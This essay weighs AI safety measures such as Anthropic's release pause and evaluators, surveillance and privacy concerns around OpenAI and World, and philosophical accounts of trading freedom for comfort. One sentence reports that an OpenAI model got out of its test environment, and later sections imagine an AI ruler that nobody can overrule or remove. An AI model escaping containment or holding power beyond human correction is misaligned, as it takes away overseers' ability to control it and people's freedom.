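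Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This pause was separate from the training delay, though some headlines merged the two. The company temporarily limited its employees' use of one frontier model. It gave outside evaluators, including some from METR, which tests frontier models, access similar to that of its staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable.

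These steps would slow AI progress by different amounts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay by itself postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it from now on, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose would postpone it by about two months. All these figures are very uncertain, but it makes sense that a repeated wait slows progress more than a single delayed training run. Six weeks may still be enough to secure the weights better, which was the main purpose of the delay.

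### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Amodei wants to control models and the companies that train them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what might be necessary if such controls were not enough. His 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not one, because the materials for them are very hard to make. If physics had allowed anybody to set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, people would have done it, and cities could hardly have survived.

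Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, which is roughly the present one, states can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

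A civilisation in that position could try to stop the dangerous technology or change people's motives, but Bostrom doubts that either would be enough in general. That leaves much stronger global government and policing good enough to stop nearly every attempt. As an example of such policing, he imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads sound and pictures, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to an officer, who can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and programs watch the officers. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, under 1 per cent of world output.

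The names are plainly ironic, and Bostrom does not recommend building this. He argues that in some possible worlds nothing less would save civilisation, and that nobody can be confident that we don't live in one of them. But his argument has several weaknesses.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" relies mainly on a thought experiment, in which Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity also draws defences from the urn, such as vaccines and detectors, and they may arrive in time. Bostrom could answer that a single black ball would be enough to destroy civilisation. But the mere possibility of one cannot justify permanent surveillance of everybody, because by that standard almost any imaginable danger could justify it.

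The system might also fail. If its software wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the eight billion wearers each day, officers would receive 80,000 false alarms daily. A single missed attacker could be enough to cause a disaster.

Even if the tags worked, whoever ran the system could use it to stay in power indefinitely, and no free country would be left from which to oppose them. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny and tries to address it by proposing oversight of the officers. But a permanent world tyranny would be a catastrophe comparable in size to the one the tags were supposed to prevent. Supporters of the tags therefore have to show that they would reduce the total risk of catastrophe, and Bostrom's paper does not establish that.

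The objection most relevant to AI is that narrower controls are usually available. Inspectors can account for uranium without watching everyone. Bostrom's household bomb rules out such controls because he stipulates that its ingredients are everywhere, but making a pathogen still takes equipment and often synthetic DNA, whose suppliers can check their customers' orders. Restricting AI models is a similarly narrow control. As long as only a handful of companies can train a model with some dangerous ability, a government can supervise those companies instead of billions of people.

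People who fear mass surveillance have a reason to favour restricting access to powerful AI. Altman himself told Theo Von that governments would want to monitor how people use AI. The more people have a dangerous ability, the stronger their governments' desire to do so will be. Altman could reply that good enough defences would make monitoring unnecessary, and for software that may turn out to be true.

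### Companies as gatekeepers

Restricting access also has a drawback, because it lets a few companies decide who may have the strongest tools. Anthropic judges which abilities are too dangerous for the public and which applicants should get them, while having the unrestricted model itself. Pausing public releases can widen the gap between what the company's employees can do and what everyone else can. The first partners for Mythos Preview included Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Choosing them was sensible because so much of the world depends on their products, but it gave some of the world's most powerful companies a new source of power before others had it.

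Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who are invited in by a company and earn far less than its employees will, he argues, either apply for jobs there or be outmatched. He thinks the likelier precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Nolan's report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day it announced the training delay may also be relevant. The rise suggests that caution can be good for business, though it doesn't make the delay insincere.

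Amodei's main answer is a public regulator. Karpf says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, but that is hard to reconcile with the June essay and even harder to reconcile with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where Amodei asks for laws on testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. He would let the government block internal training as well as public releases. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. But until Congress passes such a law, Karpf is right about the evaluators, because Anthropic can still withdraw their access.

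A public regulator would be a gatekeeper too, and governments have already used such power. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. A government that can block a model can also punish a company it dislikes, or keep the best models for its own agencies. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks he names, add protections against political favouritism, and require a defined procedure in place of secret judgement calls. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving a regulator this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own business. His conclusion seems right, at least where courts can overrule the regulator and voters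 can replace the people who appoint it.

Published criteria and outside audits would deal with more ordinary abuses. Anthropic already publishes some of its conditions for access. These would be a better check if the company also had to explain each refusal and applicants could appeal to someone outside it. Auditors could examine the refusals as well as the models, and paying them through an industry-wide levy would partly address Karpf's worry about salaries. These changes would make restricted access more like aircraft certification and less dependent on a private company's favour.

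### How long restriction can hold

Restricting access protects people only while nobody else makes the same ability freely available. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and TechRadar notes most major Chinese developers publish open weights. Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, without applying for access. On those figures, a restriction on a new ability might last a year at best. Anthropic's own restrictions have been shorter. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company went from a handful of approved users to a public version, with safeguards, in less than three months.

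In software, even a few months of restriction help, because defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that make open-source software more secure. This is very close to what Altman means by resilience, except that the defenders get a head start. Both approaches are needed here, since repairs come too late if attackers have the model from the first day, and the extra months are useless if nobody repairs anything.

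Biology is much less favourable to defenders, because, as Amodei notes, attackers have a strong advantage. That is a good argument for restriction, but it also means that the defences are unlikely to be ready when the restriction ends. Developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of models before publishing the weights, and suppliers of synthetic DNA could screen every order. Governments could also agree to ban the publication of models with certain abilities, but China would have to join. Lifland thinks that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, while keeping the export controls on chips that China resents. If governments reach no agreement and the other barriers fail, they will have little left to control except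 the people who might misuse such a model, and they will have a strong reason to watch those people.

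## The case that the warning serves OpenAI

Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit his own company, and other critics say the same of Altman. Some of them object to the attention Altman gets, some to the power he already has, and some to the personal data his products gather. These complaints don't necessarily bear on whether his warning is true. A tobacco executive who says that smoking causes cancer is still right. Each complaint may therefore be a reason to doubt Altman without being a reason to doubt that AI could bring comfort while taking away freedom and privacy.

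### The attention he gets

Two days after Politico published Altman's remark about "some bad things", Aronoff (2026) argued in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, published in The New Republic, that technology executives gain when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies. Coverage of the interview supports her. Altman had described which models should need licences and which should not, a position legislators could have debated, but many headlines focused on the phrase "some bad things".

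Attention to executives can also draw attention to regulation, though. Altman's advice to Congress in May 2023 put the idea of a licensing agency for AI on front pages, where similar proposals from academics had rarely appeared. Aronoff's argument is about how people discuss the warning, and those who believe the warning have even more reason to want a discussion about rules.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) is harsher, and compares many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". Its example is *The Gentle Singularity*, which does read like a pitch. Even a warning that AI may take away people's liberty can promote the product, since only a very powerful technology could do that. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, calls criticism that inflates its target in this way "criti-hype". It is hard to tell whether Altman's warnings are criti-hype, because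 a sincere warning and a promotional one could use the same words.

### The power he holds

Altman warns of concentrated power while running one of the companies that hold most of it. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies in general of professing respect for democracy while releasing extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

*Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, a 2023 essay by Louise Liebeskind in The New Atlantis, makes a similar charge against Altman by name. She recalls that in 2016 he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let much of the world elect representatives to a board governing AI. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why "these f***ers get to decide what happens to me". Liebeskind thinks his project has an open, democratic half and a closed, autocratic half, and that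 he can't have both. Democratic deliberation, she argues, is slow and copes badly with technology nobody has seen yet. She imagines Thomas Newcomen, whose steam engine drained a flooded coal mine in 1712, calling a summit of monarchs and serfs to settle the engine's future. They could hardly have foreseen the industrial revolution, let alone agreed on what to do about it.

Ten years after that New Yorker interview, OpenAI has no elected board and decides for itself who gets its strongest models. In the spring, Mother Jones (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI was giving its next model only to selected companies. The models whose weights it publishes are much weaker. With a billion users and a contract with the US military, OpenAI is one of the concentrations of power that Altman describes.

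If the charge of inconsistency is fair, the warning is already partly true. The criticism weakens Altman's remedy more than his warning. He recommends spreading AI widely, and OpenAI sells wide access to AI, so people have good reason to ask for evidence from other sources that this would help.

In *Altman to humanity* (Resilience, 2026), Kurt Cobb describes a different inconsistency. He contrasts Altman's remark about "some bad things" with his earlier statements that AI could destroy civilisation, and argues that people should abandon any product with a nonzero chance of destroying civilisation, whatever its benefits. Taken literally, this rule would forbid a good deal of research on viruses, including research meant to prevent pandemics. But Cobb is right that most people would expect someone with such fears to stop building the technology. AI companies usually answer that someone less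 careful would build it anyway, but each company can say this about its competitors.

Altman can also be accused of self-interest whether he supports regulation or opposes it. In October 2023, when he favoured licences for the most powerful models, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused him and the heads of two rival laboratories of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Three years later, when Altman opposed licences for older models, Gary Marcus accused him of putting the companies' profits first. Either accusation may be right, but if supporting rules and opposing them both count as evidence of greed, nobody can work out which rules are good from knowing that Altman is greedy.

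### What ChatGPT collects

The complaint about personal data concerns privacy, which Altman says people might lose. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements, wrote in the New York Times that ChatGPT's users had created an unprecedented archive of human candour, and that advertising built on it could manipulate them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, warned in 2025 that AI agents need access to nearly everything on a person's devices. Neither was responding to Altman's warning, but together their arguments amount to the charge that OpenAI is contributing to the loss of privacy he fears.

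Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), last updated on 10 September, the company collects what users type and upload, their general location, and details of their devices and how they use the service. It may train models on their conversations unless they opt out. If a user connects an address book, OpenAI also uploads information about people who have never used its services.

ChatGPT's memory brings much of this together. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among its sources. A background process called "dreaming" picks out useful details from the user's chats. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the system's score for factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it,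 or turn memory off. But the summary may be incomplete, and deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it. Someone who wants ChatGPT to forget a divorce may have to delete the chat, the saved memory and several files, and disconnect an email account.

In 虎嗅网's Chinese version of the Senra interview, Altman says that he now feels limited less by the model's intelligence than by how little information it has about him, and that he wants it to have as much as possible. He imagines an agent that reads every internal message at OpenAI and every customer's story, which he has no time to do. The wish is sensible, but it is also a mild form of the bargain he warns about, since he would give up privacy for convenience, and many of the messages are other people's. He also risks much less than a customer would, because he runs the company that would hold the data.

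In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History, a Mac tool that goes some way towards this. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) explains that the software logs clicks, typing and switches between programs, but only in apps and websites the user has approved. OpenAI's servers process the log, a model turns it into written summaries, and the Mac stores these as plain text. ChatGPT can then tell the user what she was working on before lunch. Unlike its predecessor, Chronicle, Computer History doesn't take screenshots. It doesn't record sound either, so it is much less intrusive than the assistant Altman described that month, which might watch screens and record calls.

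The tool stays off until the user turns it on, but its summaries are unencrypted, so other programs on the same account may be able to read them. OpenAI also advises people to turn it off while they talk to anyone who has not agreed to it, but few will remember to do this every time.

Agents can also see what is in a person's accounts. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer for paying users. The user signs in to a website through a secure form that hides the password from the model, and the session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. An earlier tool, since withdrawn, worked from screenshots of its own browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, authorised staff and contractors could view these screenshots to investigate abuse, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve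 the models.

OpenAI is also planning a device for the home. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) describes a speaker, planned for release in early 2027, that would learn about its users and their surroundings. OpenAI has not sold one yet, so outsiders can't check what information it will keep, but visitors can't adjust the settings on a speaker in someone else's home.

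Advertising gives the company a new use for all this. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that tests began in the United States on 9 February 2026. Only adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads. The system chooses them partly from the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, may also use past chats and memory. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but never the conversations. OpenAI does not place ads beside discussions of health or politics. People on the free plan can gain a little more privacy by turning ads off, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation.

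These rules address the worry that advertisers will read people's chats. Hitzig's worry is harder to address, because it concerns what OpenAI itself may be tempted to do with the chats once advertising covers much of its costs. The company says it does not optimise for the time people spend on ChatGPT and that advertisements don't influence its answers, but outsiders have no good way to check either claim.

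### How long it keeps the data, and who can get it

Most retention periods depend on the user, as OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and the company's other help articles set out:

| Data | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days, unless the user saves them |
| Saved memories | Until the user deletes them; logs may last another 30 days |
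| Computer History activity logs | Up to 48 hours on the user's Mac |
| Computer History summaries | On the Mac until the user deletes them |
| Advertising history | Until the user clears it, then up to 30 days |
| Screenshots from the withdrawn agent | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days |

OpenAI may keep data longer for security or legal reasons. It can also keep a chat that it has already separated from the user's identity for training.

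Those who can obtain personal data under OpenAI's privacy policy include its contractors, any company that takes over its business and, for a work account, the employer. OpenAI may also give data to government authorities when the law requires it or when the company decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. That discretion is very broad, even if the company uses it sparingly.

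Some business customers get stronger protection. They can keep their content on infrastructure they control, or have OpenAI store it encrypted with keys they control. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of those keys. Extending this protection to everyone would be harder, because memory and personalised advertising both depend on software that can read people's chats.

### The New York Times case

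A lawsuit showed that a court can stop OpenAI from keeping its promise to delete chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI without permission. The newspaper later argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence by deleting chats, because some of them might show ChatGPT reproducing its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not the Enterprise plan for businesses. For more than four months, when these users deleted a chat, it disappeared from their view but OpenAI kept it.

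By the time OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, the two sides were fighting over disclosure. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and settled for a sample of 20 million, out of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In November Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed and limits on who could read them. OpenAI accused the newspaper of invading its users' privacy and said that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and so had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose telephone calls the government had secretly recorded.

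OpenAI was defending itself as well as its users, since the chats might have helped the newspaper's case. Its motive made no difference to the outcome. Because OpenAI had stored an enormous number of private conversations for ordinary commercial reasons, a court could order it to hand some of them to a third party, without any government having planned surveillance.

### Privilege for conversations with AI

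Altman's answer to this problem is a legal privilege for conversations with AI. Courts generally can't force a lawyer to reveal what a client said in confidence, and many jurisdictions similarly protect conversations with doctors and therapists. Altman proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, a few weeks after Wang's preservation order. The next month he told Theo Von that the law should protect conversations with AI as it protects those with a therapist or lawyer, eWeek reported, and in September he told Tucker Carlson that this was the AI policy he would most like to see passed. American law has not moved toward such a privilege so far. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

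The proposal would help with one of Altman's fears, that governments will want to read what people ask AI. It would also help OpenAI, which could have used the privilege to refuse to give the publishers anything. But a privilege only limits what courts and the police can demand. It would not stop OpenAI from training models on a conversation or using it to choose an advertisement. A lawyer also owes clients confidentiality and loyalty, and would lose her licence for selling advertising space based on what they told her. If Altman wants people to talk to AI as they talk to a lawyer, OpenAI should accept the lawyer's duties along with the privilege.

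### World and the price of an iris

Altman also co-founded World, originally called Worldcoin, a project separate from OpenAI that scans people's eyes. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs the irises, and software turns their pattern into a code that shows the holder to be a unique human being. The purpose is reasonable, since AI makes it easy to invent convincing people online. But in many countries World attracted users by giving them cryptocurrency, and regulators objected:

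- Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024, after complaints that the project had scanned minors and did not let people withdraw their consent.
- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop in May 2024. She found the collection of face and iris images unnecessary and the retention period, up to ten years, too long.
- South Korea fined the organisations behind it about 1.1 billion won (roughly $830,000) in September 2024 but let them continue.
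- Bavaria's regulator, which acts for the European Union in this case, ordered World in December 2024 to let people delete their data completely. World appealed.
- Brazil banned payment for scans in January 2025.
- Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete the data it had gathered there.

World says it deletes the images by default and splits the codes among several organisations, so that none holds a complete code. That would answer some of the Hong Kong commissioner's concerns. Brazil's regulator had a different concern, that money could interfere with free consent, especially for people who badly needed it, and the Kenyan court took a similar view. The same concern applies to the bargain in Altman's warning, because someone who accepts comfort in return for privacy may not have much choice.

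World damages Altman's standing as a defender of privacy more than any OpenAI policy does. It also makes his warning more credible, because millions of people have let its Orb scan their eyes, many for a modest sum.

### Whether user control is enough

Data that people use for their own ends is different from data that others use against them. A woman who lets ChatGPT read her email to plan a holiday has not lost her freedom, but she would if the police read the same email to find out whom she meets. OpenAI's controls are better than its harshest critics imply. Computer History is optional, people can delete their chats, and the company has fought disclosure in court.

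However, the difference lies in who uses the data, and the same stored conversations can serve either purpose. Users control their conversations only as long as the company's policy, its owners and the courts allow, and the other people mentioned in them never had any control. So criticism of OpenAI's data practices, unlike most criticism of Altman's motives, bears on whether the warning is true. It makes the part about privacy more plausible, though it doesn't show that anyone is using ChatGPT's data to control people.

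The law may matter more here than Altman's sincerity. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* notes that OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of Computer History's first release. OpenAI also initially withheld personalised advertisements from the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Its products and motives are the same in Europe as in the United States, so Europe's stricter privacy rules are the most likely reason for the difference.

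## Whether comfort without freedom is a loss

Altman's warning assumes that a comfortable life without freedom is a bad one. He called such a life horrible but did not explain why, and many people might disagree. A woman who cleans offices at night to pay for her mother's care could reasonably think comfort is worth the loss of freedom. Writers debated this question long before anyone built an AI, and three of them did so in enough detail to be useful here.

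### Three older versions of the bargain

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's 1880 novel *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan tells his brother Alyosha a story about Christ returning to Spain during the Inquisition. The Grand Inquisitor, an old cardinal, arrests Christ and explains why the Church no longer wants him. Christ had refused to turn stones into bread because he did not want to buy obedience. The Inquisitor thinks this was cruel to ordinary people, because they can't bear to decide for themselves what is right. He predicts that they will eventually say "Make us your slaves, but feed us." His Church will give them work, songs, permission to sin and an answer to every question of conscience, and they "will have no secrets from us". He believes this will make everyone happy except the hundred thousand who rule.

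The Inquisitor admits that bread is not enough, since people with plenty to eat and nothing to live for would rather die. So his Church must also give them a purpose, and it has to lie to do so, because he doesn't believe in the heaven he promises. Alyosha objects that nobody has ever met rulers who do this for the people's good, and that the real ones just want power. The same doubt applies to anyone who offers to run the world with AI for other people's good.

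Forty years earlier, in *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville had described a version without a tyrant. He expected that the rulers of democratic nations might become guardians instead. Such a government would provide for people's needs, arrange their pleasures and manage their main concerns. Unlike a parent, who wants the child to grow up, it would keep its citizens in "perpetual childhood". It would seldom force anyone to do anything, but it would surround them with small rules until they stopped exercising their will and eventually lost the ability. He was therefore inclined to think freedom more necessary in small matters than in great ones.

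Tocqueville thought elections would not cure this. Citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master, and people who no longer managed their own affairs would choose badly. He still thought an elected guardian far preferable to one who answered to nobody. His argument is a problem for Altman and Amodei, who both rely on democratic control of AI, because elections could continue while voters lost the habits that make elections worth holding. But modern welfare states are some evidence against him. The Danish government does a great deal for its citizens, and more than 80 per cent of them regularly turn out to vote.

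In his 1932 novel *Brave New World*, Huxley gives the best arguments to a ruler. The World State grows its citizens in bottles, conditions them to like their work and supplies a drug, soma, for any remaining unhappiness. Mustapha Mond, one of its Controllers, defends it to a young man known as the Savage, who grew up outside it reading Shakespeare. Mond admits that the state has had to give up art, science and religion. It has also nearly eliminated solitude by teaching people to hate it and leaving them almost no chance of it. When the Savage says that easy pleasures degrade a man, Mond asks, "Degrade him from what position?" and argues that the man is perfect by that society's standards.

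Anyone who thinks contented people can be badly off has to explain how. In *Brave New World*, the Savage appeals to God and to Shakespeare, and ends by claiming "the right to be unhappy". Mond responds by listing what comes with that right, including typhoid, cancer, hunger and torture.

The list is less fair than it sounds, because curing typhoid doesn't require a dictator. In a later foreword, Huxley wrote that the story's "most serious defect" was giving the Savage only two options, both more or less insane, and that he would now add a third. The Inquisitor makes a similar assumption when he insists that freedom and enough bread for everyone can't exist together. If AI makes a country rich, its people don't obviously have to give up their liberty to enjoy the wealth. A ruler who tells them they must is probably demanding their liberty in exchange for something he could have given them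 anyway. He may still be able to demand it if he owns the machines and they have nothing else to bargain with.

### Three notions of freedom

Suppose an AI system governs a country kindly and competently. It runs the hospitals, the courts and the economy, and it pays everybody a generous income from what its machines produce, so it needs no taxes. It is so good at settling quarrels early that it has never had to forbid or punish anything. But nobody can dismiss it or overrule it, and it could stop anyone from doing anything. Whether its citizens have lost their freedom depends on what freedom means.

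The philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished two kinds of freedom in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". Under the first, negative liberty, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with what they could otherwise do. By this measure, the citizens have lost nothing and may even have gained, since they have more money and no laws to obey. Berlin recognized this implication, writing that a "liberal-minded despot" could allow his subjects a large measure of personal freedom. Constant surveillance wouldn't reduce this kind of freedom either, as long as nobody acted on the recordings, though people who know that someone is watching often restrain themselves.

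Berlin's other notion, positive liberty, is self-mastery, which means that a person is free to the extent that her decisions come from her own reasons. A citizen keeps part of this freedom because she still chooses her work, her friends and her religion. But she and her neighbours no longer govern themselves, and many defenders of self-mastery count a share in public decisions as part of it. She could lose the private part as well, without any interference, if she consulted the system about everything until her only reasons were the ones it gave her. This is roughly what worried Tocqueville.

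Berlin distrusted this notion of freedom because a ruler can claim to know what someone's "real" self wants and then force her to do it in that self's name. If an AI could predict what people would want on reflection, that claim would be better justified than it has been for any ruler in history. The prediction might still be wrong, and she would have no way to insist on being asked.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, the Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit set out a third notion of freedom, non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly. He asks readers to imagine a slave whose gentle master never gives an order. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, she would be free for as long as he left her alone. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because she does everything with his permission and has good reason to keep him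 in a good mood. By this definition, the citizens of the benevolent AI government are in her position and have lost their freedom entirely. Making the system kinder would not restore it. They would need some power over the system, such as courts it must obey or a vote that can remove it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the idea of freedom as non-interference, have a good reply. They argue that a real slave is unfree because her master very probably will interfere if she annoys him. If it were certain that he never would, her claim to be unfree would have no basis. They add that if the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free, since anyone's neighbours could band together and lock them up.

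This disagreement probably has no solution that would satisfy both sides if the AI ruler is perfect, but it matters much less for any AI ruler that people could build. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system would stay kind for a hundred years, and in July OpenAI could not keep a much weaker one inside its test environment. The chance of interference is therefore well above zero, so even people who care only about interference have reason to want a check on it.

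Non-domination also connects the two dangers that Altman keeps apart. If the AI obeys a small company, then the company dominates everyone else, and that is concentration of power. If the AI obeys nobody, the system itself holds the unchecked power, and that is loss of control. (Pettit writes about domination by agents, so this assumes that an AI system can be one.) Small changes to the case show how far the three notions differ:

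| Government | Non-interference | Self-mastery | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind AI that nobody can remove | No loss | Loss of self-government; private life may be unaffected | Loss |
| The same AI, but citizens can overrule and remove it | No loss | Smaller loss, if citizens really do decide the important things | Little or no loss |
| An elected parliament that bans smoking | Loss | Loss for some; perhaps a gain for a smoker who wants to stop | Little or no loss, if citizens share control of it equally |

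### The case for a kind ruler

All of this may seem irrelevant to someone who thinks that only how well people's lives go ultimately matters. On that view, freedom is valuable because it usually makes lives better, since people tend to know their own needs and rulers tend to look after themselves. But the imaginary AI knows people's needs better than they do and has no interests of its own, so neither reason applies, and it is unclear what would be wrong with letting it rule.

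Whether comfort without freedom is a loss is a harder question than it looks from a rich country. Nearly five million children die every year before they turn five, most of them from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. Somebody who would refuse a kind and competent ruler on principle is asking parents to lose their children for the sake of that principle. A defender of freedom can say that such a ruler will never exist, or that governments could save the children without one. Both answers are reasonable, but neither shows that freedom would be worth those deaths if keeping it really required them.

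Some people in AI accept the conclusion. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Scott Alexander as saying that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and she asks where most of humanity would have consented. Alexander could share her doubt about alignment, because he is describing a case in which it has already been established. But if people's well-being is all that counts, their consent matters only for its effects, so a reader who thinks consent also matters in itself has a reason to reject the view that only well-being counts.

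Defenders of a kind ruler can also point out that people already defer to experts a great deal, and that this hardly feels like tyranny. Passengers don't vote on how to land an aeroplane, and patients take drugs whose chemistry they don't understand. But the passengers chose where to go, they can use another airline next time, and a regulator can ground the pilot. They have handed over one task, for a few hours, to someone who answers to others. The philosopher David Estlund replies "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" to the general claim that those who know best should rule.

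Expertise doesn't settle every question, either. A doctor may know that a treatment will add four months to a patient's life and make most of those months miserable, but medical knowledge can't determine whether that's worth it to the patient. Patients sometimes ask the doctor to decide, and that can be reasonable. In practice, advising people on how to reach a goal is hard to separate from choosing the goal for them, and an adviser who is nearly always right will tend to end up doing both.

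John Stuart Mill, though he cared deeply about well-being, rejected even a good despot. In 1861 he asked, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?" He thought they would become passive, with nothing to practise their minds on. A sufficiently competent ruler could presumably foresee this and leave people some decisions to make. But these would be exercises set by the ruler, which could take the decisions back whenever people chose badly. Similarly, Mond's government in Huxley's novel requires a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenaline, to provide the benefits of fear and rage without any danger. Decisions the ruler can take back would satisfy only people who are content to feel in charge without having control.

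### The experience machine

In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She might believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Others could plug in too, so nobody would need her to look after them. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel, because they also want to actually do things and to be a certain sort of person.

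Nozick then imagined a "result machine" that would produce in the real world whatever results its user would have produced. He wrote that the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us". The result machine has had much less attention than his experience machine, but it is a better model of a benevolent AI government, because under such a government patients really are cured and people really are fed, and all that is missing is the citizens' part in achieving this.

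In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reported an experiment that turned Nozick's question round. Perhaps people refuse the machine because they prefer the life they already have, whatever it is. He asked students to imagine that a stranger came to the door and told them they had been living in an experience machine all along, because of a mistake. They could stay, and forget the conversation, or leave for reality. He varied what the stranger told them about their real lives, with roughly two dozen students in each group:

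- When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine.
- When the stranger gave no details of real life, 46 per cent chose to stay.
- When real life meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent chose to stay.

De Brigard thought attachment to the status quo explained the no-details and Monaco results better than a love of reality or pleasure did. If people cared about reality above almost everything, far more of the students given no details should have left, and if they cared only about pleasant experiences, more than half should have chosen Monaco. The groups were small, so the gap between 46 and 50 per cent isn't meaningful. The prison result isn't very surprising, since someone can value reality a great deal and still not want to live in a prison cell. But the experiment shows that refusing Nozick's machine is weak evidence that someone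 deeply loves truth.

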